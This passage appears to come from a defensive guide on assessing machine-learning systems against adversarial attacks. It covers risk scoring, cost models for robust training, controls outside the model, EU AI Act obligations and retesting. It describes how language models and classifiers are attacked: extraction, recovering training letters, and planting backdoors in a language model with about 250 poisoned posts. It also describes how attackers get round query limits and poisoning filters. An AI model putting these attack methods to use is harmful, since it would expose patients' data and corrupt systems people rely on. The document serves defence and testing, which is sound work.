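FRAME scores an attack by multiplying its feasibility, success rate and impact. An owner could use these scores to decide which attack families need strict marks. Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems. For each system, the table shows the highest poisoning score and the highest privacy score in the top five. Privacy attacks include extraction and the reconstruction of training data. The table also shows three experts' joint rating of FRAME's accuracy. All the numbers are out of 10.

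| System | Poisoning | Privacy | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of product reviews | Not in top five | 2.7 | 9 |
| Email malware filter | Not in top five | 6.2 | 9 |
| Mobile network traffic control | 7.0 | Not in top five | 10 |
| Ranking of product images | 4.7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Satellite beam control | 6.4 | Not in top five | 10 |
| Scoring of product relevance | 3.7 | 1.5 | 8 |

Evasion scored highest in every system except mobile network traffic control, where a backdoor did. The email filter's privacy score was more than twice the review system's, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of emails and the owners' legal obligations. The hospital and the manufacturer differ in much the same way.

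The system owners' agreement with the rankings is partly circular, because FRAME's scores already included their answers about how much each kind of harm would matter. The experts' ratings are better evidence, even though the experts saw the rankings first. They gave one of the top five attacks, the reconstruction attack on the product relevance system, only about 2 out of 10 for relevance. FRAME had also scored it low, at 1.5, but a top-five list includes five attacks even when fewer matter.

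Nobody attacked the six systems to check the rankings, so the study measures only how well the rankings agree with opinion. FRAME could help the hospital decide to test for leaks first, but it can't establish that the model would pass those tests.

### Does the model itself need to be robust?

A team whose model fails the scorecard can change the model or the system around it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should change the system. They say robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and robust models are usually less accurate.

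Their argument starts with a simple cost model, designed for evasion. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that robust training costs. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes only its usual mistakes. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worthwhile only when

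*z* < *pA*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, robust training is justified only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. The assumptions favour the robust model, so less favourable ones would make this limit even lower.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can cost far more than a mistake. A customer who gets a loan in error may repay it, while a fraudster moves the money abroad. If an attack costs *r* times as much as a mistake, their equation gives

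*z* < *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

With *r* = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, robust training is worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy by as much as 47 points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, that limit falls back to about 0.94 points. The answer depends mostly on *r* and *p*, and few companies know either.

They then rate how realistic each attack is. For attackers without white-box access, they call evasion realistic, poisoning unrealistic, and inversion and model theft solvable by other means. They consider all white-box attacks impractical, since someone with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm. For example, an intruder who could alter a medical scan undetected could instead alter the diagnosis in the patient's record.

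Their eight case studies mostly support this view. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition check and issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have added fingerprint checks, or cryptographic keys issued in person, rather than a more robust face recogniser. In another, researchers copied a translation model for one pair of languages. Copying a service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, so building a new service might be no harder. An antivirus product was an exception. Attackers could study it on their own computers and learn which strings of text made malware look harmless, and Raff and colleagues concluded that robust training was one of the few workable defences.

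The advice to take robustness seriously applies for now to governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. Other companies will probably need to follow it eventually, as conventional security improves and attacking the model becomes the easiest option.

Raff and colleagues' reassurance is weakest for extraction, inversion and poisoning, the three attack families on this kind of scorecard. They call poisoning unrealistic partly because an attacker who must alter a lot of data has better uses for the effort. Two years later, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on. Raff and colleagues also left Microsoft's Tay chatbot out of their case studies because people had corrupted it by hand, without machine learning, though the incident embarrassed Microsoft just as much.

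The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence about extraction and inversion. Someone copying a model can look like an ordinary customer, and someone inverting a stolen copy on their own computer leaves no trace. The cost model doesn't fit these attacks either, because their harm isn't proportional to their share of the traffic. An attacker might recover one patient's letter with a tiny fraction of the hospital's queries.

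Finally, the "solvable" judgment relies heavily on differential privacy, which Raff and colleagues say is easy to add to an API. The privacy guarantee weakens as the API gives more noisy answers based on the same records. If each answer has ε = 0.1, then by the simplest accounting a thousand answers have a combined ε of 100, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

Their advice is therefore still reasonable for the manufacturer, which can probably filter its data for much less than a new training method would cost. They also observe that criminals currently earn more from hospitals through ransomware than they would by attacking models. But some attackers may not be motivated by money, such as a patient's former spouse who wants one letter.

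### Controls outside the model

A query limit makes large attacks slow. If the hospital allows each account 100 queries a day, the 50,000-query extraction attack takes 500 days with one account or 50 days with ten. Trying 1,000 times to recover each of 20,000 letters would take one account more than 500 years. The limit gives a single targeted patient much less protection, because the former spouse needs only 1,000 attempts at one letter, which takes ten days.

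Attackers can also evade the limit by opening more accounts. Raff and colleagues suggest asking for a credit card at sign-up, which raises the cost of each account. The limit might have to be very low to stop attackers from copying an image classifier, as the MixMatch results showed.

FRAME assumes that showing only a system's final decisions completely stops every attack that needs probabilities, so it sets the risk from those attacks to zero. Other attacks are still possible. In the email filter case, the attacker could see only whether a message arrived, yet reconstruction of the training emails still scored 6.2. The LOKT inversion attack doesn't need probabilities either.

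For its language model, the hospital could withhold word probabilities, limit the length of answers and block any answer that copies a passage from a letter. But an attacker who submits the start of a suspected letter and sees the answer blocked learns that the letter was probably in the training data. Returning a different answer without comment would reveal less than showing an error message.

Checks on data sources reduce the poisoning dose. Raff and colleagues recommend attaching a digital signature to each record and its label, so that the owner can detect any later change and return to an earlier version. This would help the hospital if someone tampered with its stored letters, but it wouldn't help the manufacturer with a post that was already malicious when the scraper downloaded it, because the malicious version is the one that would be signed.

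The manufacturer could instead accept at most five posts from each author, so that an attacker would need 50 accounts to plant 250 posts. It could also filter out suspicious posts, but an attacker could still get 250 posts past a filter that removes 90% of poisoned posts by writing 2,500, which could be done quickly with a language model.

Raff and colleagues also suggest auditing a random sample of predictions to set an upper bound on *p*. This works only for attacks that auditors can recognise, and an extraction query may look like an ordinary one.

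### Testing with the controls on

The tester should run the suite once on the bare model and once on the whole system, and report both results. The first result shows what an insider, or someone who has stolen the parameters, could do. The tester should compare the second with the pass mark for outsiders.

The attack has to start before the control it tests. To test whether the hospital removes identifying details reliably, the tester plants letters with invented names before the removal step. To test the manufacturer's limit on posts per author, the tester adds poisoned posts under invented accounts to the downloaded data, then applies the limit and the filters. Suppose the results are as follows.

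| Test | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: planted records recovered | 6 of 300 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Manufacturer: trigger success, 1,000 posts from 10 accounts | 94% | 3% |
| Manufacturer: trigger success, 1,000 posts from 100 accounts | 94% | 92% |

The hospital now passes the test for memorised text. The manufacturer passes against ten accounts, because only 50 posts get through, but fails against a hundred, because 500 do. Its specification should have stated the number of accounts as well as the number of posts. If an attack from a hundred accounts seems plausible, the manufacturer could ignore posts from accounts less than a year old and test again.

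The tester should switch off one control at a time. If the hospital's result stays at zero without the query limit, the limit isn't protecting the letters, and the hospital could relax it for doctors who use the service heavily. The tester should also count the ordinary requests each control blocks, since a filter that refuses half of all patients' questions would produce an excellent leak score.

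### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the main European rule on the security of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't prescribe an attack suite or a pass mark. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that such a general rule needs detailed standards to complete it.

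It isn't settled whether Article 15 covers extraction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads it as being about how a system behaves when somebody interferes with it, not about preventing theft of the model. The article's cybersecurity rules begin with attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and extraction alters none of these. But the article later mentions confidentiality attacks, which CEN/CLC, the joint committee behind the draft European standard prEN 18282, defines to include extraction, inversion and membership inference. A provider who tests for all three would be covered under either reading.

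*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching the relevant provider duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also found no earlier study that had systematically gathered the requirements for a robustness audit.

The duties don't apply yet, because an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone systems and medical devices among the regulated products. If the hospital's model is part of a medical device that the Act treats as high-risk, the later date applies. The manufacturer's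 repair assistant may not count as high-risk.

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 closed on 14 July 2026. The draft's scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, which could lead to something like pass marks. The text may still change, and it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary procedure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, leaving comments to be addressed in the next version. If they use it for this standard, the first edition could be close to the draft.

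According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), providers of high-risk systems covered by the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products may also show compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the essential requirements of those general rules.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is intended to help organisations of any size understand, detect and mitigate security threats to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is therefore more likely to help the hospital list its threats than to provide a limit on how many leaked letters are acceptable. For now, providers have to choose their own attacks and pass marks and be ready to justify them.

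### When to test again

A scorecard describes one version of a system under one set of attacks. The draft European standard has a clause on events in a system's life that should trigger testing, and a team can write its own list of such events before deployment.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Extraction and data leaks; poisoning too if the data sources or training procedure have changed |
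| New output format | Extraction and data leaks through the API |
| New group of users | Every test whose budget or assumed access has changed |
| New or relaxed control | The tests that the control affects, with the rest of the system running |
| New attack | The family it belongs to, on the version now in use |

Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining as a defence, because an attack prepared against an old model may fail on its replacement. For a model trained on public posts, though, each retraining also gives attackers another chance to add poisoned data. The manufacturer should keep a copy of the previous data and model so that it can restore them if the new version fails.

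A new output format is easy to overlook because the model doesn't change. If the hospital's developers start returning word probabilities so that an app can highlight uncertain answers, they remove one of the model's controls. A change of users can also go unnoticed. If the manufacturer offers its repair assistant to customers, outsiders can type the trigger themselves instead of needing an engineer to paste it in.

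A model can fail against a new attack even if the system hasn't changed. After the usual check on an undefended model, the team should run the new attack on the deployed one. The team should also decide in advance how to respond if the model fails. The hospital might limit the API to registered doctors the same day, while it retrains the model and repeats the leak test.
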